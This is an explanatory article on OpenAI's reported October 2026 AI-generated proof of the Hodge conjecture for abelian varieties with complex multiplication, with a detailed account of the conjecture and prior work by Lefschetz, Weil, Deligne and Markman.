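# OpenAI's October 2026 proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and how mathematicians responded

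## What the Hodge conjecture says

OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model on 6 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The results include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a class of geometric objects, according to *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), an overview of the collection by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The proof drew attention because the full conjecture is among the best-known problems in mathematics and carries a prize of one million dollars.

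The Hodge conjecture is about shapes defined by polynomial equations. These shapes have holes, which topologists define precisely, and some of the holes are related in a special way to the shape's complex coordinates. The conjecture is that every such special hole comes from smaller shapes inside the original one, also defined by polynomial equations. The British mathematician William Hodge proposed it in 1950. OpenAI's proof leaves the general conjecture open.

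### Varieties and their holes

A point of complex projective space is a list of complex numbers, not all zero, where two lists count as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. A projective variety is the set of points where a given collection of homogeneous polynomials all vanish. Homogeneous means that every term in a polynomial has the same total degree, so whether the polynomial vanishes at a point doesn't depend on which multiple of the list is used. The variety is smooth if it has no corners, cusps or self-crossings. A smooth variety of dimension $n$ looks, near each of its points, like ordinary complex space with $n$ coordinates. Each complex coordinate amounts to two real ones, so the variety has $2n$ real dimensions, and what geometers call a curve is a surface in real terms. For instance, the solutions of the cubic equation $y^2z = x^3 - xz^2$ form a torus, the surface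 of a doughnut.

Cohomology describes the holes in a space. On a torus, one loop runs around the tube and another runs around the central hole. Neither can shrink to a point while staying on the surface, and neither is the edge of a patch of the surface. Every other loop counts as a whole-number combination of these two, so the first Betti number of the torus is 2. In general, the $k$-th Betti number of $X$ is the number of independent closed $k$-dimensional pieces of $X$ that do not bound anything in $X$.

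A cohomology class of degree $k$ is a rule that assigns a number to every closed $k$-dimensional piece, respects addition, and assigns zero to every boundary. The class is rational if all the numbers are rational. The rational classes form a vector space $H^k(X,\mathbb{Q})$ whose dimension is the $k$-th Betti number, and allowing complex numbers gives the larger space $H^k(X,\mathbb{C})$. In practice, one gets these rules by integrating a differential form, an expression built from symbols such as $dx$ and $dy$, over each piece.

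None of this uses the complex coordinates. Hodge brought them in. In coordinates $z_1,\dots,z_n$ one can write any form with the symbols $dz_j$ and their complex conjugates $d\bar z_j$, and a form has type $(p,q)$ if each of its terms contains $p$ factors $dz$ and $q$ factors $d\bar z$. Hodge proved that this sorting carries over from forms to cohomology classes:

$$H^k(X,\mathbb{C}) = \bigoplus_{p+q=k} H^{p,q}(X).$$

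Every class thus splits in exactly one way into parts of different types, and complex conjugation swaps type $(p,q)$ with type $(q,p)$. On the torus, the degree 1 classes form a two-dimensional space, with one dimension of type $(1,0)$, from $dz$, and one of type $(0,1)$, from $d\bar z$.

### The statement

A Hodge class is a rational class of degree $2p$ that has type $(p,p)$. Rationality depends only on the topology of $X$, so a rational class stays rational when one deforms the complex structure of $X$, but its type usually changes because type depends on that structure.

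An algebraic cycle of codimension $p$ is a formal combination, such as $3Z_1 - 2Z_2$, of subvarieties of $X$ of dimension $n-p$. Each such subvariety $Z$ has a cohomology class $[Z]$ of degree $2p$, which assigns a number to every closed piece of $X$ of real dimension $2p$. To compute it, one nudges the piece until it crosses $Z$ cleanly and counts the crossing points with signs. The count is finite because the dimensions $2p$ and $2(n-p)$ add up to $2n$, the real dimension of $X$, so the crossings are isolated points.

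The conjecture is that on every smooth complex projective variety $X$, for every $p$, the Hodge classes are exactly the rational combinations of classes of subvarieties:

$$H^{2p}(X,\mathbb{Q}) \cap H^{p,p}(X) = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_i c_i\,[Z_i] \;:\; c_i \in \mathbb{Q},\ Z_i \subset X \text{ of codimension } p \Big\}.$$

van Geemen and Rapagnetta (2026), in *Hyperkähler sixfolds, abelian fourfolds of Weil type and a Hodge class*, give it in this form.

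One half of the equation is a theorem with a short proof. The class $[Z]$ is rational because it comes from counting points. We can find its type by integrating forms $\omega$ of degree $2(n-p)$ over $Z$. Since $Z$ has only $n-p$ complex coordinates of its own, any product of more than $n-p$ factors $dz$ vanishes on it, and likewise for $d\bar z$. The integral is therefore zero unless $\omega$ has exactly $n-p$ factors of each kind. If $[Z]$ had a part of type $(a,b)$ with $a \neq b$, some form of type $(n-a,n-b)$ would have a nonzero integral over $Z$, but all such integrals are zero. So $[Z]$ has type $(p,p)$ and is a Hodge class.

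The other half is the conjecture. A Hodge class is given as a list of numbers, its integrals over closed pieces of $X$, and a proof has to produce subvarieties from a condition on those integrals. There is no general method for finding the polynomials that define these subvarieties, and $X$ may have no obvious subvarieties except those made by intersecting it with subvarieties of the surrounding space.

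The word "rational" is essential to the statement. Hodge originally used whole-number coefficients, but Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch showed in the early 1960s that this version is false. János Kollár later found an example that is easier to picture, a very general three-dimensional variety defined by a single equation of degree 125 in four-dimensional projective space. Its whole-number classes of degree 4 are all multiples of one Hodge class, the class that a curve of degree 1 would have. Kollár proved that every curve on the variety has degree divisible by 5, so no whole-number combination of curves has this class. But slicing the variety with a plane gives a curve of degree 125, and $\tfrac{1}{125}$ of that curve has the right class, which is enough when the coefficients are rational. Real coefficients would admit far too many classes, as the product of two elliptic curves will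 show.

### Degree 2

Solomon Lefschetz proved the conjecture for $p=1$ in the 1920s, before Hodge posed the general problem. He showed that every Hodge class of degree 2 is the class of a divisor, which is a combination of subvarieties of codimension 1. This result is now called the Lefschetz (1,1) theorem, and it holds even with integer coefficients.

The modern proof uses line bundles. A line bundle on $X$ is a continuously varying family of complex lines, one for each point of $X$. Every whole-number class of degree 2 is the class of such a bundle. The lines can be chosen to vary holomorphically, meaning in a complex-differentiable way, exactly when the part of the class of type $(0,2)$ is zero, as it is for a Hodge class. A holomorphic line bundle on a projective variety always has a section that behaves like a ratio of polynomials, with zeros and poles along subvarieties of codimension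 1. The zeros minus the poles form a divisor with the original class.

This machinery has no counterpart for $p \geq 2$. A second theorem of Lefschetz transfers the result from degree 2 to degree $2n-2$, which settles the conjecture for all varieties of dimension at most three. The first case not covered is that of degree 4 classes on four-dimensional varieties. If the Hodge classes of degree 2 generated all the others, the conjecture would follow, because intersecting divisors gives subvarieties of higher codimension. Cao's *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* recounts that David Mumford and John Tate pursued this approach in the 1960s until Mumford found a four-dimensional abelian variety with Hodge classes that do not come from divisors. André Weil then saw, using only linear algebra, that an extra symmetry produces such classes, now known as Weil classes, on a whole family of abelian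 varieties. He doubted that they came from subvarieties. He saw "not the slightest reason to believe" the conjecture and thought a counterexample would do geometers a service.

### An elliptic curve times itself

An abelian variety is a projective variety whose points form a group, with addition given by polynomial formulas. Over the complex numbers, an abelian variety of dimension $g$ is a torus of $2g$ real dimensions. Abelian varieties of dimension 1 are called elliptic curves. A complex elliptic curve $E$ is the complex plane modulo a lattice, so two complex numbers represent the same point of $E$ if they differ by $m + n\tau$, where $m$ and $n$ are integers and $\tau$ is a fixed complex number that is not real.

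The product $E \times E$, whose points are pairs of points of $E$, is an abelian variety of dimension 2, and one can work out its Hodge classes by hand. Write the two complex coordinates as $z_1 = x_1 + \tau y_1$ and $z_2 = x_2 + \tau y_2$ with real $x_j$ and $y_j$. There are six ways to choose two of the four symbols $dx_1, dy_1, dx_2, dy_2$, so the second Betti number is 6, and a rational class of degree 2 has the form

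$$r\,dx_1 dy_1 + s\,dx_2 dy_2 + a\,dx_1 dx_2 + b\,dx_1 dy_2 + c\,dy_1 dx_2 + d\,dy_1 dy_2$$

with six rational coefficients. Sorted by type, the six dimensions are $1 + 4 + 1$: one from $dz_1 dz_2$, one from $d\bar z_1 d\bar z_2$, and four of type $(1,1)$, from the products of one $dz$ with one $d\bar z$.

A rational class has type $(1,1)$ exactly when its product with $dz_1 dz_2$ is zero. Multiplying out, one finds that $r$ and $s$ disappear and that the remaining coefficients must satisfy

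$$a\tau^2 - (b+c)\,\tau + d = 0.$$

Most $\tau$ satisfy no quadratic equation with rational coefficients except the trivial one. In that case $a$ and $d$ are zero and $c = -b$, which leaves $r$, $s$ and $b$ free, so the Hodge classes have rank 3. If $\tau$ satisfies a nontrivial rational quadratic equation, there is one more independent solution and the rank is 4. The elliptic curves with such a $\tau$ are the ones with complex multiplication, meaning that multiplication by some non-integer complex number maps the lattice into itself.

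All of these classes come from curves inside $E \times E$, which always contains $E \times \{0\}$, $\{0\} \times E$ and the diagonal, the set of pairs $(x,x)$. Any two of these three curves meet in one point, and each has intersection number 0 with itself, because one can slide it off itself. If a combination of the three with coefficients $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$ had class zero, intersecting it with each curve in turn would give $\beta+\gamma = 0$, $\alpha+\gamma = 0$ and $\alpha+\beta = 0$, so all three coefficients would be zero. The three classes are therefore independent and span the rank-3 space. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta also count three independent divisor classes for the product of any general abelian variety with itself.

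In the general case, the class of every other curve is a combination of the classes of $E \times \{0\}$, $\{0\} \times E$ and the diagonal. For example, the graph of doubling, the set of pairs $(x, 2x)$, meets the first of these curves in four points and each of the other two in one. Its class is therefore $-[E\times\{0\}] + 2\,[\{0\}\times E] + 2\,[\text{diagonal}]$.

Complex multiplication gives a new curve. Let $\tau = i$, which satisfies $\tau^2 + 1 = 0$. Multiplication by $i$ maps the lattice to itself, so the pairs $(x, ix)$ form a curve in $E \times E$. This curve meets $E\times\{0\}$ and $\{0\}\times E$ once each and the diagonal twice, at $x = 0$ and $x = (1+i)/2$. If its class were a combination of the classes of those three curves, these intersection numbers would make it $[E\times\{0\}] + [\{0\}\times E]$. But that sum has self-intersection number 2, while the new curve has self-intersection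 number 0. The graph of multiplication by $i$ therefore gives the fourth class.

The Lefschetz theorem guaranteed this outcome because everything here happens in degree 2, but the example still illustrates the conjecture in general. When $\tau$ happens to satisfy a quadratic equation, there is an extra Hodge class, and that class comes from a geometric object. The example also shows that the conjecture would fail with real coefficients, because the real classes of type $(1,1)$ always form a space of dimension 4, while without complex multiplication the classes of curves span only three dimensions.

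### Proving a special case

A proof of a special case covers only some degrees, as Lefschetz's did, or only some varieties. Mathematicians have long favoured abelian varieties because they are concrete enough to compute with and, from dimension four on, can have Hodge classes that do not come from divisors. Floccari and Fu (2025), in *The Hodge conjecture for Weil fourfolds with discriminant 1 via singular OG6-varieties*, call the abelian varieties with Weil classes "an important testing ground". They also describe how work by Eyal Markman, together with older results, settled the conjecture for all abelian varieties of dimension four. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta credit Markman with proving it for abelian varieties of every dimension up to five.

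OpenAI's result instead covers abelian varieties of any dimension, but only those with complex multiplication (CM). Roughly, this means that the variety has as large a commutative system of symmetries as its dimension allows. The product $E\times E$ with $\tau = i$ is an example. There are infinitely many CM abelian varieties in each dimension, but they are isolated points in the continuous families of abelian varieties. 机器之心 describes them as highly symmetric objects that are far from the whole problem.

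Proving any number of special cases does not prove the full conjecture unless someone also shows that the general statement reduces to them. Refuting it would take only one Hodge class on one variety that no algebraic cycle produces. Partial answers were common in the October release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of its 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. None of the results solved a Millennium Prize Problem, according to the summary accompanying The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

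### The age of the problem

Hodge did the underlying work between 1930 and 1940, according to AI寒武纪's Chinese article *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？*. He presented it at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1950. Cao dates the lecture, which contained the original version of the conjecture, to five days after a plenary lecture by Weil at the same congress. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made the conjecture one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has a prize of one million dollars, according to TechSpot. The conjecture was 76 years old when OpenAI published its proof, so "century-old" is inexact, though the part Lefschetz solved does go back about a century.

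### Formal proofs

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and formulas, and other mathematicians check them by reading. A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program called a proof checker can check every step against the rules of logic. The proof checker relevant here is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, holds definitions and theorems that new proofs can build on. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms. A person must still read the Lean statement and judge whether it is the intended theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a mistake at this step yields "a theorem that is true and off target". Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the problems in the October release. 机器之心 reported on 7 October that there was no formal proof of the Hodge result, and OpenAI warned in its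 own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

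## What had been proved before the AI result

Mathematicians disproved the whole-number version of the conjecture about ten years after Hodge proposed it. The rational version has no known counterexample, but by mid-2026 mathematicians had proved little of it beyond Lefschetz's theorem and results for abelian varieties of low dimension.

### Whole-number coefficients

Atiyah and Hirzebruch's counterexamples are torsion classes, which are nonzero elements of cohomology with integer coefficients that become zero when multiplied by some positive integer. A torsion class assigns zero to every closed piece of the variety, so it becomes zero in cohomology with rational or complex coefficients. It therefore has no part of the wrong type and is automatically a Hodge class.

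Atiyah and Hirzebruch used vector bundles to show that some torsion classes do not come from subvarieties. Any subvariety $Z$ of a smooth projective variety has a finite resolution by vector bundles, a sequence of bundles that together encode the functions on $Z$. This resolution defines an element whose leading term is $[Z]$ in K-theory, the cohomology theory built from vector bundles. Certain operations on cohomology with integer coefficients send every such leading term to zero, and the simplest of them raises the degree by three. The proof therefore needs a variety with a torsion class that this operation does not send to zero. Such a variety can be built by dividing another variety by a finite group that acts on it without fixed points, because the quotient's cohomology contains the group's cohomology in low degrees. The group of order eight generated by three commuting elements of order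 two gives a suitable class of degree 4.

These operations do not disprove the rational conjecture because their values are torsion. Multiplying a class by a suitable integer removes the obstruction, and with rational coefficients one can then divide by that integer.

Abelian varieties have no torsion in their cohomology, yet the whole-number version of the conjecture fails for them too. Engel (2026), in *Matroids and the integral Hodge conjecture*, presented joint work with de Gaay Fortman and Schreieder showing that it fails in every dimension from four up. The counterexample is the class $\Theta^{g-1}/(g-1)!$, where $\Theta$ is a divisor class of the simplest kind on an abelian variety of dimension $g$. As in Kollár's example, a multiple of the class does come from a curve, since intersecting $g-1$ divisors of class $\Theta$ gives a curve with class $\Theta^{g-1}$.

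### Mumford's example and Weil's construction

Mumford's abelian fourfold (a four-dimensional abelian variety) was a more serious warning because its extra classes are rational. According to *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (Broe, 2026), Pohlmann published the example in 1968. Weil generalised it to every even dimension.

Let $A$ be an abelian variety of dimension $2n$, and let $K=\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-d})$ be an imaginary quadratic field, where $d$ is a positive integer. Suppose that $K$ acts on $A$, meaning that $A$ has a map $f$ to itself that respects addition and satisfies $f(f(x)) = -dx$. The space $H^1(A,\mathbb{Q})$ has dimension $4n$ over the rationals, and it becomes a $2n$-dimensional vector space over $K$ when $\sqrt{-d}$ acts on it through $f$.

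With complex coefficients, the space splits into two eigenspaces of dimension $2n$,

$$H^1(A,\mathbb{C}) = W \oplus \overline{W},$$

where $f$ multiplies $W$ by $\sqrt{-d}$ and $\overline{W}$ by $-\sqrt{-d}$. Since $f$ preserves types, $W$ has a part of type $(1,0)$ and a part of type $(0,1)$. The variety is of Weil type if both parts have dimension $n$.

Now take the top exterior power of $H^1(A,\mathbb{Q})$ over $K$. It consists of products of $2n$ elements, with scalars from $K$ allowed to move from one factor to another. It has dimension 1 over $K$ and hence dimension 2 over the rationals, and it sits inside the cohomology of degree $2n$:

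$$HW(A) = \textstyle\bigwedge^{2n}_K H^1(A,\mathbb{Q}) \subset H^{2n}(A,\mathbb{Q}), \qquad HW(A)\otimes\mathbb{C} = \textstyle\bigwedge^{2n} W \oplus \bigwedge^{2n}\overline{W}.$$

The line $\bigwedge^{2n}W$ is spanned by the product of the elements of a basis of $W$, of which $n$ have type $(1,0)$ and $n$ have type $(0,1)$. The line therefore has type $(n,n)$, and so does its complex conjugate. It follows that every element of $HW(A)$ is a Hodge class, called a Weil class. If the multiplicities were unequal, say $a$ and $b$, the product would have type $(a,b)$ and the argument would fail.

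For $n=1$ the Weil classes have degree 2 and Lefschetz's theorem covers them. The first new case is $n=2$. Choose coordinates on the fourfold so that $f$ multiplies $z_1$ and $z_2$ by $\sqrt{-d}$ and $z_3$ and $z_4$ by $-\sqrt{-d}$. Conjugation reverses the sign of the eigenvalue, so $W$ has the basis $dz_1, dz_2, d\bar z_3, d\bar z_4$. Its top exterior power is the line through

$$\eta = dz_1\, dz_2\, d\bar z_3\, d\bar z_4,$$

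which visibly has type $(2,2)$. The Weil classes are the rational classes among the combinations of $\eta$ and $\bar\eta$.

On some fourfolds these classes do come from divisors. One example is the product of four copies of the elliptic curve with $\tau = i$, where $f$ multiplies two coordinates by $i$ and the other two by $-i$. The divisor classes on this fourfold span everything of type $(1,1)$, including $dz_1 d\bar z_3$ and $dz_2 d\bar z_4$, and $\eta$ is the product of those two up to sign.

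This fourfold belongs to a family with four complex parameters, and most of the other members have almost none of its divisor classes. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta review the calculation for a very general member, whose divisor classes are all multiples of a single class $\omega$. Its Hodge classes of degree 4 form a space of dimension 3, spanned by $\omega^2$ and the Weil classes. A number $x$ in $K$ acts on this space, multiplying $\omega^2$ by $(x\bar x)^2$ and $\eta$ by $x^4$. For $K=\mathbb{Q}(i)$ and $x = 2+i$, these factors are 25 and $-7+24i$, so no nonzero Weil class is a multiple of $\omega^2$. The action also means that it is enough to prove one nonzero Weil class algebraic, because its image under $x$ is then algebraic too, and the two span $HW(A)$.

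Mumford's fourfold is one of the CM members of such a family. For a typical CM fourfold of Weil type, the divisor classes are combinations of the four products $dz_j\,d\bar z_j$. Multiplying two divisor classes never gives $\eta$, because $\eta$ contains no $dz_j$ together with $d\bar z_j$.

### Why Weil expected a counterexample

In *Secant sheaves and Weil classes on abelian varieties*, Markman (2025) quotes a February 1965 letter from Tate to Serre describing Weil's reaction to Mumford's example. Weil left it to Tate and Mumford to find the missing cycles and added, "I shall rather attempt to show there is no such cycle."

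Weil had reasons for this. The construction above produces the classes from the action of $K$ on a vector space, without using any subvariety. Also, on a very general member of the family, every divisor has a class proportional to $\omega$, so intersecting divisors gives only multiples of $\omega^2$. Nobody knew how to construct a surface with any other class.

### Deligne's theorem

Pierre Deligne's theorem, published in 1982, shows that Hodge classes on abelian varieties share an important property with classes of algebraic cycles. It grew out of Weil's attack on the Hodge conjecture. Cao recounts that Benedict Gross, while looking for a thesis topic, adapted Weil's ideas to prove an identity between integrals. Deligne asked whether Gross had proved the Hodge conjecture, and a few weeks later sent him a three-page manuscript that developed into the theorem.

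The theorem concerns the field automorphisms of the complex numbers, the rearrangements of $\mathbb{C}$ that preserve addition and multiplication. There are infinitely many, and all except the identity and complex conjugation are discontinuous. Applying such an automorphism $\sigma$ to the coefficients of the equations of a variety $X$ gives another variety, $X^\sigma$. The automorphism takes subvarieties of $X$ to subvarieties of $X^\sigma$. It also takes cohomology classes to cohomology classes if they are described algebraically, for example by differential forms with algebraic coefficients. But integrals are limits, and a discontinuous $\sigma$ does not preserve limits. So if a class has rational integrals on $X$, there is no obvious reason why its image should have rational integrals on $X^\sigma$.

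A Hodge class is absolutely Hodge if, for every $\sigma$, the corresponding class on $X^\sigma$ is also a Hodge class, after a standard normalisation by powers of $2\pi i$. Classes of algebraic cycles are absolutely Hodge. Deligne proved that all Hodge classes on abelian varieties are too.

Milne (2025), in *Abelian motives and Shimura varieties in nonzero characteristic*, sets out the proof. It starts from the principle that if a class stays a Hodge class throughout a connected family and is absolutely Hodge on one member, it is absolutely Hodge on all of them. Deligne applied this to families of Weil type that contain a member on which the Weil classes are algebraic, as they are on the product of four elliptic curves above. The Weil classes on every member are then absolutely Hodge. Every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety is a sum of classes pulled back from Weil classes of this kind,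 so the theorem follows for CM varieties. Any abelian variety with a Hodge class belongs to a family that contains a CM variety and on which the class stays a Hodge class, so the principle extends the theorem to all abelian varieties.

If the opening principle held with "algebraic" in place of "absolutely Hodge", the same steps would prove the Hodge conjecture for all abelian varieties. Nobody has proved that version. When one deforms a variety, a subvariety need not deform with it, even if its class remains a Hodge class. Deligne's theorem rules out one way a Weil class could fail to be algebraic, but it produces no cycles. *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* (2021) notes that absolutely Hodge classes would be algebraic if the Tate conjecture, which is also open, were true.

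Deligne came to see the conjecture as less essential than the theory it was meant to support. In a 2013 interview that Milne quotes, Deligne said that another purely algebraic notion of cycle with the same properties would work just as well.

### Schoen's cycles

Families of Weil type differ in their dimension, in the field $K$ and in a third quantity, the discriminant. A divisor class $\omega$ compatible with $K$ defines a Hermitian form on a $K$-vector space of dimension $2n$, and the determinant of this form is a rational number. Changing the basis multiplies the determinant by a norm, a number $s\bar s$ with $s$ in $K$, so the discriminant is defined as the determinant up to norms. For $K=\mathbb{Q}(i)$ the norms are the sums of two rational squares, and 3 is not such a sum, so discriminants 1 and 3 are different. The form has $n$ positive and $n$ negative signs, so the discriminant is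 positive for fourfolds ($n=2$) and negative for sixfolds ($n=3$). Infinitely many values occur for each $K$ in both cases.

The families with discriminant $(-1)^n$ are called split and are the most accessible. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta show that any family containing the product of a general abelian variety with itself is split, and such products are a natural starting point for constructions.

Chad Schoen used curves with symmetry to find the first cycles for whole families of abelian varieties of Weil type. Patel and Zhang (2026), in *Algebraicity of Hodge classes on some generalized Prym varieties*, explain where the cycles come from. The construction starts with a curve $C'$ of genus 3 and a curve $C$ that covers it three times, with a symmetry of order 3 permuting the three sheets. The part of the Jacobian of $C$ that does not come from $C'$, called the Prym variety, is an abelian fourfold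 of Weil type for $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$.

The unordered sets of four points on $C'$ form a variety of dimension 4, which maps to the Jacobian of $C'$, of dimension 3. The fibre over almost every point is a projective line, but over one point it is a projective plane. The threefold covering of curves induces a threefold covering of the space of point sets. A projective plane has no nontrivial coverings, so three separate copies of the plane lie above it. Differences between the copies give a two-dimensional space of algebraic classes, which correspond to the Weil classes on the Prym variety.

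The method depends on a symmetry of order 3 or 4, so it works only for the fields $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$ and $\mathbb{Q}(i)$. The table lists the results on Weil classes for imaginary quadratic fields, as recorded by Markman and by Floccari and Fu.

| Proved by | Dimension | Field $K$ | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen | 4 | $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$ | any |
| Schoen; van Geemen | 4 | $\mathbb{Q}(i)$ | 1 |
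| Schoen | 6 | $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$ | $-1$ |
| Koike | 6 | $\mathbb{Q}(i)$ | $-1$ |
| Markman, earlier work | 4 | any | 1 |
| Markman, 2025 | 6 | any | $-1$ |
| Markman, 2025 | 4 | any | any |

### Markman's method

Deligne's argument left open how to keep an algebraic class algebraic along a family. Markman (2025) addressed this problem in *Cycles on abelian 2n-folds of Weil type from secant sheaves* by replacing subvarieties with coherent sheaves, which generalise vector bundles and are easier to deform. Each sheaf has a Chern character, a cohomology class that is always algebraic.

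Markman starts with the Jacobian $X$ of a genus 3 curve $C$, which is an abelian threefold. The product of $X$ with its dual $\hat X$ is a sixfold on which every imaginary quadratic field $K=\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-d})$ acts as Weil's construction requires. This sixfold lies in a nine-parameter split family. Markman needed a sheaf on $X\times\hat X$ whose Chern character, suitably normalised, involves a Weil class and stays a Hodge class throughout the family.

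Such sheaves come from pairs of simpler sheaves on $X$. Let $\Theta$ be the standard divisor class on $X$, and let $F$ be the sheaf of sections of the line bundle of $\Theta$ that vanish on $d+1$ translated copies of $C$ inside $X$. Since $C$ has class $\Theta^2/2$, a short calculation gives

$$\mathrm{ch}(F) = 1 + \Theta - \frac{d}{2}\Theta^2 - \frac{d}{6}\Theta^3.$$

The Chern character $\mathrm{ch}(F)$ is a rational combination of the real part of $\exp(\sqrt{-d}\,\Theta)$ and its imaginary part divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The number of curves is $d+1$ so that the terms match. Geometrically, $\mathrm{ch}(F)$ lies on a line that meets a certain variety in two complex conjugate points. Such a line is a secant, so Markman calls $F$ a secant sheaf.

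A correspondence due to Dmitri Orlov turns a pair of secant sheaves on $X$ into an object on $X\times\hat X$, and Markman showed that the dual of this object is, up to a shift, a sheaf $\mathcal{E}$ of rank $8d$. The secant condition ensures that the normalised Chern character of $\mathcal{E}$ stays a Hodge class on every sixfold of the family. The degree 6 part of this character has a nonzero Weil component.

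To keep this class algebraic, one has to deform the sheaf along with the sixfold. The obstructions to doing so lie in the vector space $\mathrm{Ext}^2(\mathcal{E},\mathcal{E})$. The semiregularity map sends each obstruction to a cohomology class that measures how far the Chern character is from remaining a Hodge class. If the map is injective and the Chern character remains a Hodge class, the obstruction is zero. Ragnar-Olaf Buchweitz and Hubert Flenner proved that the sheaf then deforms, generalising a theorem of Spencer Bloch.

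The map is not injective for $\mathcal{E}$ itself. Markman therefore arranged the translated curves symmetrically under finite groups and divided the sixfold by the resulting symmetries. On the quotient, a twisted version of the sheaf satisfies the condition. This gives algebraic Weil classes on an open part of the family. The members on which a given class is algebraic form a countable union of closed subsets, and since this union contains an open part of the family, it must be the whole family.

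The result for sixfolds implies that Weil classes on all fourfolds of Weil type are algebraic, by an argument that goes back to Schoen. Discriminants multiply in products, so for any fourfold $V$ of Weil type, some abelian surface $S$ of Weil type makes the discriminant of $V\times S$ equal to $-1$. A Weil class on $V\times S$ is built from Weil classes on $V$ and $S$, and those on $S$ have degree 2 and come from divisors. Intersecting the algebraic class on $V\times S$ with such a divisor and projecting to $V$ gives a nonzero Weil class on $V$, which is therefore algebraic.

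Earlier work had reduced the conjecture in dimension up to five to this statement. Work by Ben Moonen and Yuri Zarhin, together with a result of José Ramón Marí for products of surfaces, had shown that divisors and Weil classes generate all Hodge classes on abelian fourfolds. Sergei Tankeev had proved that divisors are enough on a simple abelian fivefold, meaning one that contains no smaller abelian variety except a point. On other abelian fivefolds, divisors and Weil classes pulled back from fourfolds are enough. The conjecture thus holds for every abelian variety of dimension at most five, and Li (2026) relied on it as a known theorem in *The Tate conjecture for abelian fivefolds over finite fields*.

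Two other arguments, one by Floccari and Fu and one by van Geemen and Rapagnetta, independently support this for fourfolds of discriminant 1. Both map the fourfolds to six-dimensional hyperkähler varieties, which carry a special two-form. Van Geemen and Rapagnetta take the second Chern class of the variety's tangent bundle and pull it back to the fourfold, where it is a Weil class. This avoids the difficulty with deformations because every smooth variety has a tangent bundle. Neither argument covers fourfolds of other discriminants, so for most fields those cases rest on Markman's sheaves.

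### What remained open in 2026

Dimension six was the first open case for abelian varieties. *McMullen's curve, the Weil locus, and the Hodge conjecture for abelian sixfolds* (Mostaed, 2026) describes the problem for Weil classes on sixfolds as "completely open" outside discriminant $-1$. The paper lists three obstacles for certain CM sixfolds: they are isolated points, they do not arise from secant sheaves, and nothing controls their discriminant. Isolation is a lesser obstacle because a CM sixfold of Weil type also belongs to a nine-parameter family, and a proof for the family would cover it. Markman's theorem covers CM sixfolds of discriminant $-1$ this way, so the main difficulty is the discriminant.

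Schoen's trick would prove the result for the other sixfolds if it were known for split families in dimension eight. Markman's construction extends to curves of higher genus, but the proof that the sheaves are semiregular works only in genus 3. The survey expresses only the hope that a stronger semiregularity theorem would cover some varieties of dimension eight and above.

Attempts to disprove the conjecture had also become less promising. Maxim Kontsevich had proposed looking for a Weil class that does not come from an algebraic cycle by degenerating abelian varieties into piecewise-linear, or tropical, objects. In *The discriminant of imaginary quadratic fields and Kontsevich's tropical approach*, Brosnan (2025) argued that this can only work for split families. Markman had by then proved the conjecture's prediction for the split families in dimensions four and six, so by Brosnan's argument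 the method could not produce a counterexample below dimension eight.

CM abelian varieties posed a different problem, because their symmetries involve larger fields. A CM field is a number field that has no real embeddings but is a quadratic extension of a field whose embeddings are all real. Imaginary quadratic fields are the simplest examples. Weil's construction works for any CM field $K$, and the Weil classes then form a space whose dimension over the rationals is the degree of $K$. Yves André proved a precise form of the reduction used in Deligne's argument, showing that every Hodge class on a CM abelian variety is a sum of pullbacks of Weil classes from varieties of split Weil type. To prove the conjecture for all CM abelian varieties, it is therefore enough to show that split Weil classes are algebraic, but this must be done for CM fields of every degree and in every dimension.

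Markman (2025), in *Secant sheaves on abelian n-folds with real multiplication and Weil classes*, extended the secant construction to general CM fields and found suitable sheaves in an example with a field of degree 4 and a curve of genus 4, but left for future work whether they deform as required. In September 2026, *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* proved the Hodge conjecture for all powers of CM fourfolds. These powers have arbitrarily high dimension, but each is a product of copies of a single fourfold.

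Milne showed in 1999 that the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties implies the Tate conjecture for all abelian varieties over finite fields. The Tate conjecture is the counterpart of the Hodge conjecture over finite fields, with a condition on symmetries in place of the condition on types. Without a proof of the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties, mathematicians were proving the Tate conjecture one dimension at a time. Broe used Markman's results to prove it for fourfolds over finite fields in August 2026, and Li proved it for fivefolds in September.

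## From the first AI proofs of 2026 to the reports about the Hodge conjecture

The first prominent AI proofs of 2026 were about points in the plane and about graphs. Reports of an AI result on the Hodge conjecture began only in September, days after OpenAI announced that it had solved another Millennium Prize Problem, about the motion of fluids.

### Two early results

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta = 0.014$ works,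 according to OpenAI's *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (2026). Mathematicians outside the company checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

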